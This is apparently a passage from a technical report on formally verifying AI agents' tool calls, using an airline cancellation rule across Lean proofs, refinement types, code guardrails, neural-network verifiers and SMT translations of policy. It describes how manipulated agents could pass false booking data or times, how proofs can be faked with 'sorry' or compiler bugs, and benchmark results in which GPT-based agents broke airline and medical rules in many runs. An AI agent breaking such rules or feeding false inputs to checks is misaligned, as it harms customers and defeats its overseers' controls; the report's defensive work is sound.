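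One defence is to check the proof again with a kernel that other people wrote. Several exist for Lean, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean itself. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* reports that the effort to verify that second checker uncovered a soundness bug. But nanoda, which did not share Kumar's bug, had an unrelated one, and according to the Lean notes, Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. An honest programmer is unlikely to hit bugs like these. They matter more when the proof comes from a stranger or an AI system, and a later section covers how to audit such proofs.

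### The cancellation rule in Lean

The rule needs a type for reservations, a proposition about them, and a function that requires a proof of the proposition:

```
structure Reservation where
  id       : String
  bookedAt : Nat
  flown    : Bool

abbrev MayCancel (now : Nat) (r : Reservation) : Prop :=
  now ≤ r.bookedAt + 1440 ∧ r.flown = false

def cancel (now : Nat) (r : Reservation)
    (ok : MayCancel now r) : String :=
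  "cancelled " ++ r.id
```

Times are in minutes from a fixed starting point, so 24 hours is 1440. `Prop` marks `MayCancel` as a proposition, which is a statement about one time and one reservation and performs no test. The argument `ok` must be a proof of that statement. The last line uses a piece of text where a real system would call the booking system.

The customer who booked at 9 a.m. on 14 May asks to cancel at 3 p.m. on the 15th. In minutes since midnight at the start of the 14th, the booking time is 540 and the current time is 2340.

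```
def late : Reservation :=
  { id := "A1", bookedAt := 540, flown := false }

#eval cancel 2340 late (by decide)
```

The last line calls `cancel` and uses `decide` to construct the proof. The deadline was 540 + 1440 = 1980, and 2340 is later, so Lean reports that the proposition is false and doesn't run the function. If the booking time were 1140, or 7 p.m. on the 14th, Lean would accept the call. The proposition is defined with `abbrev` because `decide` doesn't unfold propositions defined with the more usual `def`, as the Lean textbook explains.

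For a real customer, the booking time arrives from a database long after the program was compiled. The program then has to get its proof from a test:

```
def handle (now : Nat) (r : Reservation) : String :=
  if h : MayCancel now r then cancel now r h
  else "refused"
```

The `h :` names the proof that the test produces. In the first branch, `h` is a proof of `MayCancel now r`, which `cancel` requires. In the second branch, `h` is a proof that `MayCancel now r` is false. For the 30-hour reservation, the comparison 2340 ≤ 1980 fails, so the program returns "refused".

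The four-line check in the first section of this report does the same thing when it runs, but the Lean version also catches mistakes when someone later edits the program. If a programmer swaps the two branches, `h` becomes a proof that the cancellation is forbidden, so `cancel` won't accept it. Testing one reservation and cancelling another also fails to compile, because the proof applies only to the reservation that was tested. So does calling `cancel` from another part of the program without a test. With ordinary types, all of these mistakes would compile. In Lean, any call that cancels `late` at time 2340 needs a value of type `MayCancel 2340 late`, and that type has no values.

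The compiler generates no code for the proofs, so they add no run-time overhead. The compiled `handle` only compares two numbers and checks the `flown` field.

Lean would also accept a version of `handle` that refused everyone, because the type of `cancel` prevents only forbidden cancellations. To rule that version out, one proves a separate theorem:

```
theorem served (now : Nat) (r : Reservation)
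    (h : MayCancel now r) :
    handle now r = cancel now r h := dif_pos h
```

In words, `handle` performs a cancellation whenever the rule permits it. The proof is the short program after `:=`. It applies the library lemma `dif_pos`, which states that an if-then-else with a true condition equals its first branch.

In Lean, a proposition can follow `if` only when there is a procedure that decides whether it is true. Comparisons of numbers come with such a procedure, but "the customer has explicitly agreed" doesn't, so a programmer has to replace it with something a program can test, such as a recorded click on a button.

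### Refinement types

In the Lean version, the programmer passes the proof as an argument. A refinement type attaches the condition to an ordinary type instead, and an SMT solver usually finds the proof. The type of `cancel` becomes

$$\text{cancel} : (now{:}\text{Int}) \to \{r{:}\text{Reservation} \mid now \le \text{bookedAt}(r)+1440 \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{flown}(r)\} \to \text{String}.$$

Liquid Haskell is an extension that adds such types to the programming language Haskell. To check a call, it has to show that what the program knows about the argument implies the condition in the type. *An Introduction to Liquid Haskell* (2017) explains that the checker also collects the conditions of the surrounding `if` expressions. Suppose a cautious programmer calls `cancel` only for unflown reservations less than 23 hours old. The solver then has to show, for all values, that

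$$now < \text{bookedAt}+1380 \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{flown} \;\Rightarrow\; now \le \text{bookedAt}+1440 \,\wedge\, \neg\,\text{flown}.$$

The solver proves this, so the call passes without the programmer writing a proof. In Lean, the programmer would need an extra step to convert a proof about 23 hours into a proof of `MayCancel`, although a tactic for arithmetic can automate most of that step.

Refinement types serve the same purpose for recursive functions as invariants did for loops in the previous section. *Functional Pearl* (2018) uses a function that computes the length of a list. Its type specifies that the result is at least 0. For an empty list, the result is 0. For a non-empty list, it is 1 plus the result for the rest of the list, which the checker may assume is at least 0 because the function's type specifies it. The solver proves both cases automatically.

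F* combines the two approaches. It has full dependent types, and F*'s *Length-indexed Lists* defines list types much like `Vect`, including separate types for lists of even and odd length. F* also has refinement types and sends the conditions they produce to Z3. When Z3 can't prove a condition, the programmer can supply lemmas.

Lean's tactic `grind` also uses techniques from SMT solving, and *The Equational Theories Project* describes programs that call an external prover and rebuild its answer as a Lean proof. Lean's kernel checks the rebuilt proof, so nobody has to trust the external prover. In *Lava*, Rothgang, Peyrot and colleagues (2026) similarly translate a subset of Liquid Haskell programs into Rocq, a proof assistant, which then checks the proofs without the SMT solver.

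Refinement types also suit an agent's tool calls. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) uses one to restrict the function that carries out the calls to the kinds of action the agent has permission to perform. The accompanying software is in JavaScript, which has no refinement types, so it checks each call at run time and throws an error if the action isn't permitted. A Liquid Haskell version would still need a run-time check, because a compiler can't determine which call a language model will produce. However, the type checker would guarantee that the programmer had included the check.

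### The two methods compared

| | SMT solver | Dependent types in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| What one can state | formulas in the solver's theories, such as arithmetic, strings and arrays | almost any mathematical statement, including claims about lists of every length |
| Automation | the solver searches by itself once it has the formula | tactics do routine steps; a person or a language model does the rest |
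| What failure looks like | a counterexample, `unknown` or a timeout | a type error or an unproved goal, often without a counterexample |
| What one must trust | the solver, the translation of code and policy into formulas, and the specification | the kernel, the axioms and the specification, plus the compiler when the program runs |

*From Finite Enumeration to Universal Proof* (2026) shows the difference in scope for hardware that protects cryptographic keys. An earlier verification with Z3 and cvc5 covered only one value of a parameter, $q = 5$, and took 363 queries to the two solvers, which never disagreed. The Lean proof covers every positive $q$. The paper also compares the software one has to trust. Each solver has hundreds of thousands of lines of code that nobody has formally verified, whereas most of the Lean results depend only on Lean's kernel.

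For the cancellation rule, an SMT solver is the easier choice for checking one proposed call. The values are known, the formula is short, and Lean's ability to express more complex properties adds nothing. Lean is better when the claim is about the program that makes the decision and must hold for every reservation and every later edit. Refinement types are a good compromise if the conditions stay within arithmetic and the other theories that solvers handle well.

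Refinement checkers require more trust than Lean does. Rothgang and colleagues list the Haskell compiler, the refinement checker and the SMT solver as software that a Liquid Haskell user must trust. The checker also accepts without proof what programmers declare about outside libraries. In *Refinement-Types Driven Development* (2025), for example, Liquid Haskell assumes that a library function correctly tests whether a set contains an element. Liquid Haskell also treats Haskell's fixed-size integers as unbounded, as *To Zip Through the Cost Analysis of Probabilistic Programs* (2025) mentions, so the overflow problem from the previous section applies here too.

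### Programs that must finish

Lean has to reject some harmless programs to keep its logic consistent. If a function could call itself forever, one could write a function with result type False that never returns. It would count as a proof of False, and every proposition would follow. Functions that appear in proofs must therefore be total, meaning that they return a result for every input. For the same reason, a function may crash only if its result type has at least one value, since otherwise the crash could serve as a fake proof.

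Liquid Haskell needs a similar rule. *Refinement Reflection* (2016) defines the Fibonacci function only for inputs of at least 0, because the recursion would never end with a negative input.

Lean can often determine automatically that a function stops, for example when each call works on a shorter list. A loop that moves through an array from left to right is harder, because the array stays the same size and the position goes up. As in Dafny, the programmer has to supply a quantity that goes down, here the number of entries still to visit, and sometimes has to prove that it does. An agent's main loop may have no such quantity, since a customer can keep talking indefinitely. The programmer can mark such a loop as `partial`, which lets it run but prevents proofs from using its definition. The guarantee about cancellations still holds, because `cancel` and `handle` contain no loops.

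### The labour of proof

Expressive types make programs harder to change. Programmers who call an ordinary function need to know only what it returns. When a function appears inside a type, its implementation can determine whether other code compiles, and the Lean textbook warns that a harmless-looking rewrite may break programs elsewhere. Each new property may also need its own data type and library. For example, `List.zip` doesn't work on a `Vect`, so someone has to write `Vect.zip`.

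`MayCancel` avoids most of this because it is a separate proposition about an ordinary record. If the airline extends the limit to 48 hours, a programmer changes one number, and `handle` compiles as before. A rule about the whole history of a conversation would take more work, but language models now do much of that work. *log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The library's main theorem is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original.

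The post's author then attacked lean-zip and found two bugs. A commenter in the Hacker News thread about the post, *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug* (bumbledraven, 2026), pointed out that both were outside the proofs. One was a denial-of-service weakness that no specification covered, and the other was a memory error in Lean's C++ runtime.

### Axioms and unfinished proofs

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Most Lean mathematics uses three standard axioms, but a programmer can declare others, and Lean can't check that they are consistent. For example, a programmer could declare that `MayCancel` holds for every time and every reservation. All calls to `cancel` would then compile, but Lean would also accept proofs of false statements such as 2 = 5.

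Unfinished proofs are a more common problem. The word `sorry` stands for a proof that the programmer intends to write later:

```
def oops : String := cancel 2340 late sorry
```

Lean gives a warning but compiles this line. Compiled programs contain no proofs, so `oops` runs without the missing proof and cancels the 30-hour reservation. The command `#print axioms oops` reveals that the proof is missing by listing `sorryAx` among the assumptions. It traces everything that a definition depends on, so it also finds a `sorry` several files away. An airline could run this check automatically and refuse to deploy any program that relies on an axiom other than the three standard ones, which Lean's *Axioms* lists as `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

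The same command exposes proofs that rely on the compiler. The tactic `native_decide` checks a statement by running compiled code, which is faster than calculating in the kernel, but a bug in that code can make a false statement look proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a bug in a function that cuts up strings to make Lean's editor put its usual check marks beside a nonsensical proof of the theorem, although the kernel itself had no bug.

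### Data that is false or out of date

The proof in `handle` is about a record and a number, and Lean cannot check whether the record is accurate. If the airline's database still shows `flown := false` for a passenger who is in the air, `MayCancel` holds and the cancellation goes ahead. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) similarly separates the results derived in Lean from the assumptions needed to apply them to a real system.

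Nothing in the type of `handle` requires `now` to be the current time. If a caller passes 0, the comparison becomes `0 ≤ r.bookedAt + 1440`, which is true of every reservation, so any unflown booking can be cancelled. Requiring the booking time to be no later than `now` would block that call, but a caller could still pass the booking time itself as `now`. The program should read the clock in one place and let no other code choose the value of `now`.

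If the software builds the reservation record from the arguments of the agent's tool call, a manipulated agent can supply a false booking time and get a valid proof about a reservation that doesn't exist. To prevent this, the software should accept only the reservation's identifier from the agent and fetch the other fields from the database.

Even accurate data can go out of date. Suppose `handle` reads the record at 2:59 p.m., the passenger boards at 3:00, and the cancellation reaches the booking system at 3:01. The proof is still correct about the old record. Metere lists this gap between approval and execution among the risks that his type-based guarantee doesn't remove, and relies on an audit log to detect it afterwards. The airline can prevent it by having the database lock the reservation, reread it, and run the test and the cancellation in a single transaction.

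## Choosing what to verify

The cancellation rule is convenient to verify because the booking time, the flight history, the current time and the reservation named in the tool call are all on record. Much of an airline's policy is harder to verify. For example, somebody has to replace an instruction to be polite with something more definite before a solver or proof assistant can check it. One therefore has to choose the property to verify before choosing a method.

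### What a check can use

A property is ready to formalize if its truth depends only on the names of the tools the agent calls, their arguments, the recorded state and the order of the calls. Dantas and colleagues similarly define the safety of a whole plan as a formula of temporal logic (logic with operators such as "always" and "until") about a sequence of actions and states. A property is not ready if it depends on what a text means, what a person intends or what happens in the physical world.

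Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied how many rules for AI agents can be enforced by ordinary program code. They call such code a symbolic guardrail, in contrast to a second language model that judges the first. The first seven clauses in the table below follow examples in their paper, and the last is hypothetical.

| Clause | What decides it | Can code check it? |
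|---|---|---|
| No cancellation after the customer has flown part of the trip | flight status in the database | yes |
| Customers can cancel only their own reservations | the user's identifier and the owner on record | yes |
| No other tool before the customer has logged in | order of the calls | yes |
| The customer must confirm a cancellation | whether a message means "yes" | yes, if a button replaces the message |
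| The agent asks for the customer's details before the trip details | order of topics in a conversation | only after a redesign of the agent |
| No offer of compensation unless the customer explicitly asks | whether a message counts as asking | only in a cruder form |
| No information that did not come from the customer or a tool | meaning of the agent's reply | no |
| A rebooked passenger must catch the connecting flight | what happens at the airport | no |

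The benchmark's cancellation tool takes only a ticket number, so to check ownership, Hong and colleagues add the user's identifier as a second argument and compare it with the owner on record. But a manipulated agent could supply the owner's identifier, so the software should take the user's identifier from their login instead of from the agent.

### How many rules qualify

Hong and colleagues first reviewed benchmarks for testing the safety and security of agents. Their search returned 553 papers. They removed work on robotics and reinforcement learning, then used a small language model to filter out papers that proposed no benchmark, after comparing its labels with a person's on 100 papers. They read the remaining 301 papers themselves and ended up with 80 benchmarks.

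Of the 80 benchmarks, 49 gave the agent no safety or security rules. *AgentHarm*, for example, tests whether an agent will refuse to forge a passport but gives it no rule that safety comes before obedience. Another 19 gave only goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining what counts as unsafe. Together, these two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Seven had rules definite enough to verify, and five were unclear.

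Recovering the missing rules from the test data was hard. In one benchmark of office tasks, the agent should refuse to say whether a sales lead counts as qualified "considering recent discussions", because the answer would violate privacy. In another task the agent should answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both.

Five of the seven benchmarks with verifiable rules had rules for the agent as a whole, and all five were for agents with a narrow job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules. This is unsurprising, since an airline agent has a short list of tools that a person can go through one at a time, whereas an agent that controls a whole computer has no such list.

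The second part of the study asked which verifiable rules code could enforce. Hong and colleagues took three benchmarks: the airline tasks of *τ²-Bench*, the in-car voice assistant of *CAR-bench*, and *MedAgentBench*, in which an agent works with medical records. They went through each policy sentence by sentence, discarded the sentences that were not requirements on the agent, and tried to match each of the others to one of six kinds of check:

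- API validation tests the arguments of a call against the database.
- Schema constraints reject output in the wrong format.
- User confirmation puts a fixed question to the user before the call goes ahead.
- Response templates replace the model's own wording with prepared text.
- Temporal logic restricts the order of calls.
- Information-flow control tracks where data came from and where it may go.

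| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| *τ²-Bench* (airline) | 51 | 42 |
| *CAR-bench* | 18 | 17 |
| *MedAgentBench* | 57 | 34 |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

The first four kinds of check take little effort to build, and they were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements (95%). API validation alone covered 81% of the enforceable airline rules. Only five requirements, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control, the focus of much research on agent security.

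The 74% figure deserves some caution. *MedAgentBench* came without a safety policy, so the researchers had language models write one, partly through an automated hazard analysis. Without *MedAgentBench*, the share is 59 of 69, or 86%. The researchers also classified the requirements themselves, and they describe the result as a lower bound because someone might invent new kinds of check. The figure counts every requirement equally, although one rule about drug doses may matter more than ten about fog lights.

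### The remaining quarter

The other 33 requirements, 23 of them medical, fell into four groups. Some concerned the agent's manner, such as remaining neutral and offering no medical judgement. Some forbade the agent to make things up. Others prescribed a procedure within the conversation, such as asking for the customer's details first. The last group needed common sense, as with the word "explicitly" in the compensation rule.

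A designer can sometimes make such a rule checkable by changing it. Hong and colleagues suggest enforcing the order of questions by splitting the agent into stages, so that the part that handles trips starts only after the part that collects personal details has finished. For compensation, they suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The new rule is easy to check, but the tools stay blocked if a customer writes "I'd like something for the delay". The agent could also still promise compensation in its reply, because the check blocks only the tools.

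Hong and colleagues then ran agents with and without the checks. With the policy only in the prompt, an agent built on GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable airline rule in 52% of runs, and one built on GPT-5 did so in 20%. On medical tasks written to provoke violations, the GPT-5 agent broke a rule in 62% of runs even with a separate tool for each permitted operation. With the checks on, the rate was zero by definition, because the same checks determined what counted as a violation. More informatively, the agents did not complete fewer tasks with the checks on. Success rose from 59% to 72% on *CAR-bench*, perhaps because a blocked call returns an error message that lets the agent try something else. On the 50 airline tasks, the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

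### How a network becomes a formula

All of these checks apply to calls the model has already produced. A more ambitious choice is to prove something about the model itself, which people have done for small neural networks, including some that steer vehicles.

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero: $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. It behaves like an `if` statement, so a solver can describe it with two cases:

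$$(z\ge 0 \wedge \text{out}=z)\;\vee\;(z\le 0 \wedge \text{out}=0).$$

Within each case everything is linear arithmetic, which solvers handle well.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a tiny network as an example. It has one input $x$, two hidden units and the output

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x)+\text{ReLU}(-x).$$

(The paper describes the output as identical to the input. Its equations actually give the absolute value of $x$, which is the same for the inputs between 0 and 1 that it goes on to use.) Suppose we want to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. The solver receives the range of $x$ together with the negated claim, $y>1$. Two units with two cases each give four combinations:

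- If both units are active, then $x\ge0$ and $-x\ge0$, so $x=0$ and $y=0$.
- If only the first is active, then $y=x\le1$.
- If only the second is active, then $y=-x\le1$.
- If neither is active, then $y=0$.

None of the four allows $y>1$, so the claim holds for every $x$ in the range.

A network with $n$ units can have $2^n$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

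Verifiers avoid most of these cases by calculating bounds. In the example, each hidden unit produces a value between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This bound is quick to compute but too loose to prove the claim, because it ignores that the two units can't both be positive. To tighten it, the verifier can split on the first unit only. If that unit is active, then $x\ge0$, so the second unit's input is at most 0 and its output is 0, which lowers the bound on $y$ to 1. The inactive case is similar. One split therefore settles both units, and savings of this kind make it possible to verify large networks.

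### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Reluplex was an SMT solver with ReLU built into its theory of arithmetic. It extended the simplex method, which searches for values that satisfy a set of linear constraints by repairing violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex repaired violated ReLUs in the same way and split a unit into cases only after five failed repairs. Katz and colleagues found that Reluplex often had to split only about a tenth of the units, because the bounds then determined the case for all the others.

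Reluplex, an SMT solver for neural networks, was tested on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's 45 networks, with 300 ReLUs each, were meant to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Reluplex solved each of eight simple queries about two of these networks in under two minutes, while Z3 and CVC4 solved none within four hours. Reluplex also proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in one kind of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead, using about 1,240 case splits per network. Proving a harder property for 41 networks took a total of four and a half days of computing, and the other four networks timed out.

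One of the properties turned out to be a poor choice because it ruled out acceptable behaviour. It required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow, and Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, which Katz and colleagues report as acceptable.

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that recomputes bounds through the whole network after every split and replaces Reluplex's repair procedure with one that minimises the total violation. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, so it could not guarantee its answers. Marabou can produce a certificate for an `unsat` result that a separate program checks. People have applied Marabou to networks that do more than classify images, such as Decima,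 which schedules jobs on a computer cluster. They used it to check whether cluster users could get a job run sooner by lying about the resources it needs. Marabou proved that they could not for most of the job profiles examined, and found some where they could.

Developers compare such tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 entrants. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound calculations on graphics processors with case splits. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, settled 3,108. The ACAS Xu problems now have a limit of 116 seconds each.

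The networks vary enormously in size, and so do the questions:

| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | same class for every point in a box around some paraphrases |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | suitable advice throughout a range of encounters |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same class if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | same class if chosen pixels change, in some cases only one |

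The 138 million figure is a little misleading, because a proof about one pixel in one photograph covers only a minute part of the network's possible inputs. The vision transformers are closest in design to a language model, but they were given fewer layers so that the tools might be able to verify them.

The verifiers can also be wrong. The competition's organisers recorded one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from a new verifier that was still unfinished. Anyone who relies on an uncertified result therefore has to trust that the verifier is correct.

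### A steering network and a proof about the road

A solver can prove a bound on a network's output, but showing that the bound keeps a vehicle safe over a whole journey requires a further proof. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) gives such a proof for a simulated car in a crosswind. The paper's tool, also called Vehicle, connects Marabou to Agda, a dependently typed language and proof assistant similar to Lean.

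The road is 6 metres wide, so the car is on it while its distance $p$ from the centre line is at most 3 in either direction. At each step the wind changes by some amount $g$ of at most 1, and a sensor measures the position with an error $e$ of at most 0.25. The controller $c$ is a small neural network. It receives the current reading $s_{t+1}$ and the previous one $s_t$, and its output is added to the car's sideways velocity $v$. With $w$ for the wind, one step is

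$$\begin{aligned}
w_{t+1}&=w_t+g_{t+1}, & p_{t+1}&=p_t+v_t+w_{t+1},\\
s_{t+1}&=p_{t+1}+e_{t+1}, & v_{t+1}&=v_t+c(s_{t+1},s_t).
\end{aligned}$$

The property required of the network is that, for all readings $x$ and $y$ between −3.25 and 3.25,

$$|c(x,y)+2x-y|<1.25.$$

This looks arbitrary until one works out where the car will be a step later. The second equation gives $v_t+w_{t+1}=p_{t+1}-p_t$. Using this to eliminate the velocity and the wind, and writing each position as a reading minus its error, we get

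$$p_{t+2}=\underbrace{c(s_{t+1},s_t)+2s_{t+1}-s_t}_{\text{less than }1.25}\;\underbrace{-\,2e_{t+1}}_{\text{at most }0.5}\;\underbrace{+\,e_t}_{\text{at most }0.25}\;\underbrace{+\,g_{t+2}}_{\text{at most }1}.$$

The sizes add up to less than 3 metres, so the car is still on the road. The 1.25 is what remains of the 3 metres after allowing for the worst sensor errors and the worst gust.

The rest is induction. If the car was on the road at the last two steps, both readings were within 3.25, so the bound on the network applies and the car will be on the road at the next step. A car that starts at the centre with no wind and no sideways velocity moves at most 1 metre in its first step, which gets the argument going. In Agda the theorem is

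```
finalState-onRoad : ∀ xs → All ValidObservation xs → OnRoad (finalState xs)
```

Here `xs` is a list of gusts and sensor errors. The type means that, for a list of any length, the car ends up on the road if every entry is within its limits. Unrolling the steps for an SMT solver would cover only a fixed number of them.

The bound on the network is a job for Marabou. The network's inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so a reading of −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 and one of 3.25 becomes 0.90625. Vehicle converts the property into these units and negates it. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents*, show the two resulting queries, one for each way of breaking the bound:

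$$16x_0-8x_1+y_0\le 2.75 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 16x_0-8x_1+y_0\ge 5.25,$$

where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the scaled readings and $y_0$ is the network's output. If Marabou finds that neither has a solution, the bound holds. Few people could look at these inequalities and recognise a rule about a road, which is why Vehicle lets them write the rule once, in metres, and generates the queries, the Agda statement and a training objective from it. The training objective matters because a network often fails to learn such a property from examples alone.

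Agda treats the network as an unknown function and accepts the bound from Vehicle without checking Marabou's result. Vehicle stores a fingerprint of the network file, so if someone retrains the network, the Agda proof fails until Marabou has run again. Vehicle also reasons about exact numbers, while real networks round theirs, a gap much like the one between mathematical and machine integers. The formula $c(x,y)=y-2x$ would satisfy the bound perfectly without any network. Daggitt and colleagues call the car a toy scenario, and a real car would also have to avoid obstacles and reach a destination.

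### Why language models are different

The first obstacle to proving that a language model never issues a call to cancel an ineligible reservation is the model's size. A model with a trillion parameters is about 7,000 times as large as VGGNet16. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) identify the memory of a single graphics processor as the practical limit on standard bound calculations, and they try to spread the work over several processors. But more memory doesn't make the bounds tighter, and errors in the bounds tend to grow from layer to layer.

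Language models are harder still to verify because they are transformers, whose attention layers multiply together numbers that each depend on the input. A ReLU can be split into its two linear cases, but splitting doesn't remove these products, so verifiers have to enclose them in approximate bounds. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two methods that give tighter bounds.

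*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies such methods to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It tests whether the model's next token stays the same when the numbers representing one input change very slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of the sampled cases. That figure depends on a safety factor that the researchers had to raise, which lowered the certified share by 14 percentage points. Each certificate covers only one token after one input, which is much weaker than a claim about every conversation with every customer.

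The larger claim requires a description of all the inputs it covers. For the car, two ranges of numbers were enough. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that there are far too many texts to try them all, so proof is feasible only when the set of inputs has a compact formal description. Nobody has such a description for "messages in which a customer asks to cancel".

In the competition, for example, the sentence classifier's designers instead generated paraphrases of a sentence and used a separate language model to turn each into a list of 30 numbers. They treated each list as a point and found the smallest box containing all the points. The verifier then proves that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. But a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, and the box may contain points that correspond to no sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the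 language model that produced the numbers.

Correct output can be just as hard to define. Daggitt and colleagues say that their method does not easily apply to language, because language lacks clear criteria of correctness. No inequality defines a helpful or honest reply. A forbidden cancellation can be specified, because it is a particular tool call with a particular argument. But a perfect verifier would probably reject the claim that the model never makes such a call, since a single conversation that ends in one disproves it. In Hong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 broke enforceable airline rules in a fifth of runs, even with the policy in its prompt. Most work on verifying agents therefore treats the model as a source of arbitrary actions and tries to prove that the software around it stops the forbidden ones.

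## Translating a written policy into logic

Before software can block a cancellation that an airline's policy forbids, someone has to translate the policy into a formal language. A person can do this by hand, or a language model can do it, which researchers call autoformalization. Either way, no solver can prove that the formulas mean the same as the English, because a solver can only compare formulas with other formulas. Researchers therefore test translations indirectly, for example by looking for contradictions within one translation or disagreements between several.

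### The procedure

The translator first lists the variables and gives each a type and a description. The cancellation rule needs `hours` (a number) for the time since the customer booked, `flown` (true or false) for whether the customer has flown any flight on the reservation, and `allowed` (true or false) for whether the agent may cancel. Other software, often a second language model, later uses the descriptions to fill in the values. Without a description, `hours` could mean the time until departure. AWS's *Prove It, Part 2*, a guide to Amazon's verification services, calls these descriptions the most important factor in accuracy.

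A fact can't affect the result if no variable represents it. AWS gives the example of a student who says that a fake doctor's note entitles him to hand in homework late. The claim may pass if no variable records whether the note is genuine. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), a system that translates English into temporal logic, was also limited mainly by missing vocabulary when it formalized driving laws.

The translator then writes a formula for each clause. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends the if-then form for every conditional rule. If the translator writes only the conclusion, `allowed`, the solver treats it as true of every reservation.

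The next step is to state what happens in cases that no clause mentions. An employee who reads a list of permitted cancellations assumes it is complete, but a solver can treat an unlisted cancellation as either permitted or forbidden. Some policy languages have a built-in default. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, blocks any action that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. In SMT-LIB, the translator has to write the default as a formula.

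If the formulas will control an agent's tools, someone must also specify which variables need values before each call and which formula the solver should check. The encoding then needs tests and a review by a person who knows the policy.

### Four attempts at the airline policy

Winston and colleagues tried four ways of translating the airline policy in *τ²-Bench*, a document of 1,242 words.

The first approach was to prompt a language model to write SMT-LIB directly. The output had syntax errors, undefined symbols and incomplete rules, and it never worked on a realistic policy.

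The second design returned Z3's error messages to the model for repair. This produced 50 to 60 lines of valid code that omitted many essential constraints. The repair loop couldn't fix the omissions, because Z3 reports undefined symbols but can't detect when a clause of the English policy is missing.

The third design used the Automated Reasoning tool in Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for AI applications. The tool produced around 600 lines, which a language model acting as judge estimated to cover about 95% of the policy. But a rule can cover a clause and still translate it incorrectly, and many of these rules were too weak, including the one for cancellations.

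The fourth design added prompts that emphasised tight constraints. The researchers then defined missing variables, converted timestamps and simplified declarations by hand, and ran the benchmark to find and repair weak rules. They used this version in their agent. Because they tuned it on the same benchmark they used to evaluate the agent, it might do worse on new tasks.

### Permitted, or merely not forbidden

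The third design's cancellation rule stated that a booking made within 24 hours may be cancelled, but nothing prohibited cancelling an older one. Leaving out flown flights for the moment, the rule and the case of the 30-hour reservation look like this:

```
(declare-const hours Real)
(declare-const allowed Bool)
(assert (=> (<= hours 24) allowed))
(assert (= hours 30))

(push 1)
(assert allowed)
(check-sat)          ; sat
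(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (not allowed))
(check-sat)          ; sat
(pop 1)
```

`=>` means "implies". `push` and `pop` make an assertion temporary, so the script runs two separate queries. An implication is true whenever its condition is false. Since 30 ≤ 24 is false, the rule holds whether `allowed` is true or false, and both queries return `sat`.

Winston and colleagues' checker uses the first query and runs the call if the answer is `sat`, so it allows the 30-hour cancellation. The entailment test uses the second query and runs the call only if the answer is `unsat`, so it blocks this cancellation. For a booking 20 hours old, the rule forces `allowed` to be true, so the second query returns `unsat` and the call runs.

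The repair is to replace the implication with an equivalence:

```
(assert (= allowed (<= hours 24)))
```

At 30 hours `allowed` must now be false. The first query returns `unsat` and the second returns `sat`, so both checkers block the call. An implication in the opposite direction causes a different problem, as the table shows for bookings 20 and 30 hours old:

| Encoding | Runs if `allowed` is satisfiable | Runs if `allowed` is entailed |
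|---|---|---|
| hours ≤ 24 ⇒ allowed | both cancellations | only the 20-hour one |
| allowed ⇒ hours ≤ 24 | only the 20-hour one | neither |
| allowed ⇔ hours ≤ 24 | only the 20-hour one | only the 20-hour one |

When the translator omits one direction of a rule, the entailment test may block too much, while the satisfiability test may permit too much. For an agent that can cancel bookings and issue refunds, blocking too much is usually the better mistake. But the entailment test doesn't catch a dropped condition. The equivalence in the last row ignores `flown`, so both tests would approve a customer who booked 20 hours ago and has already flown.

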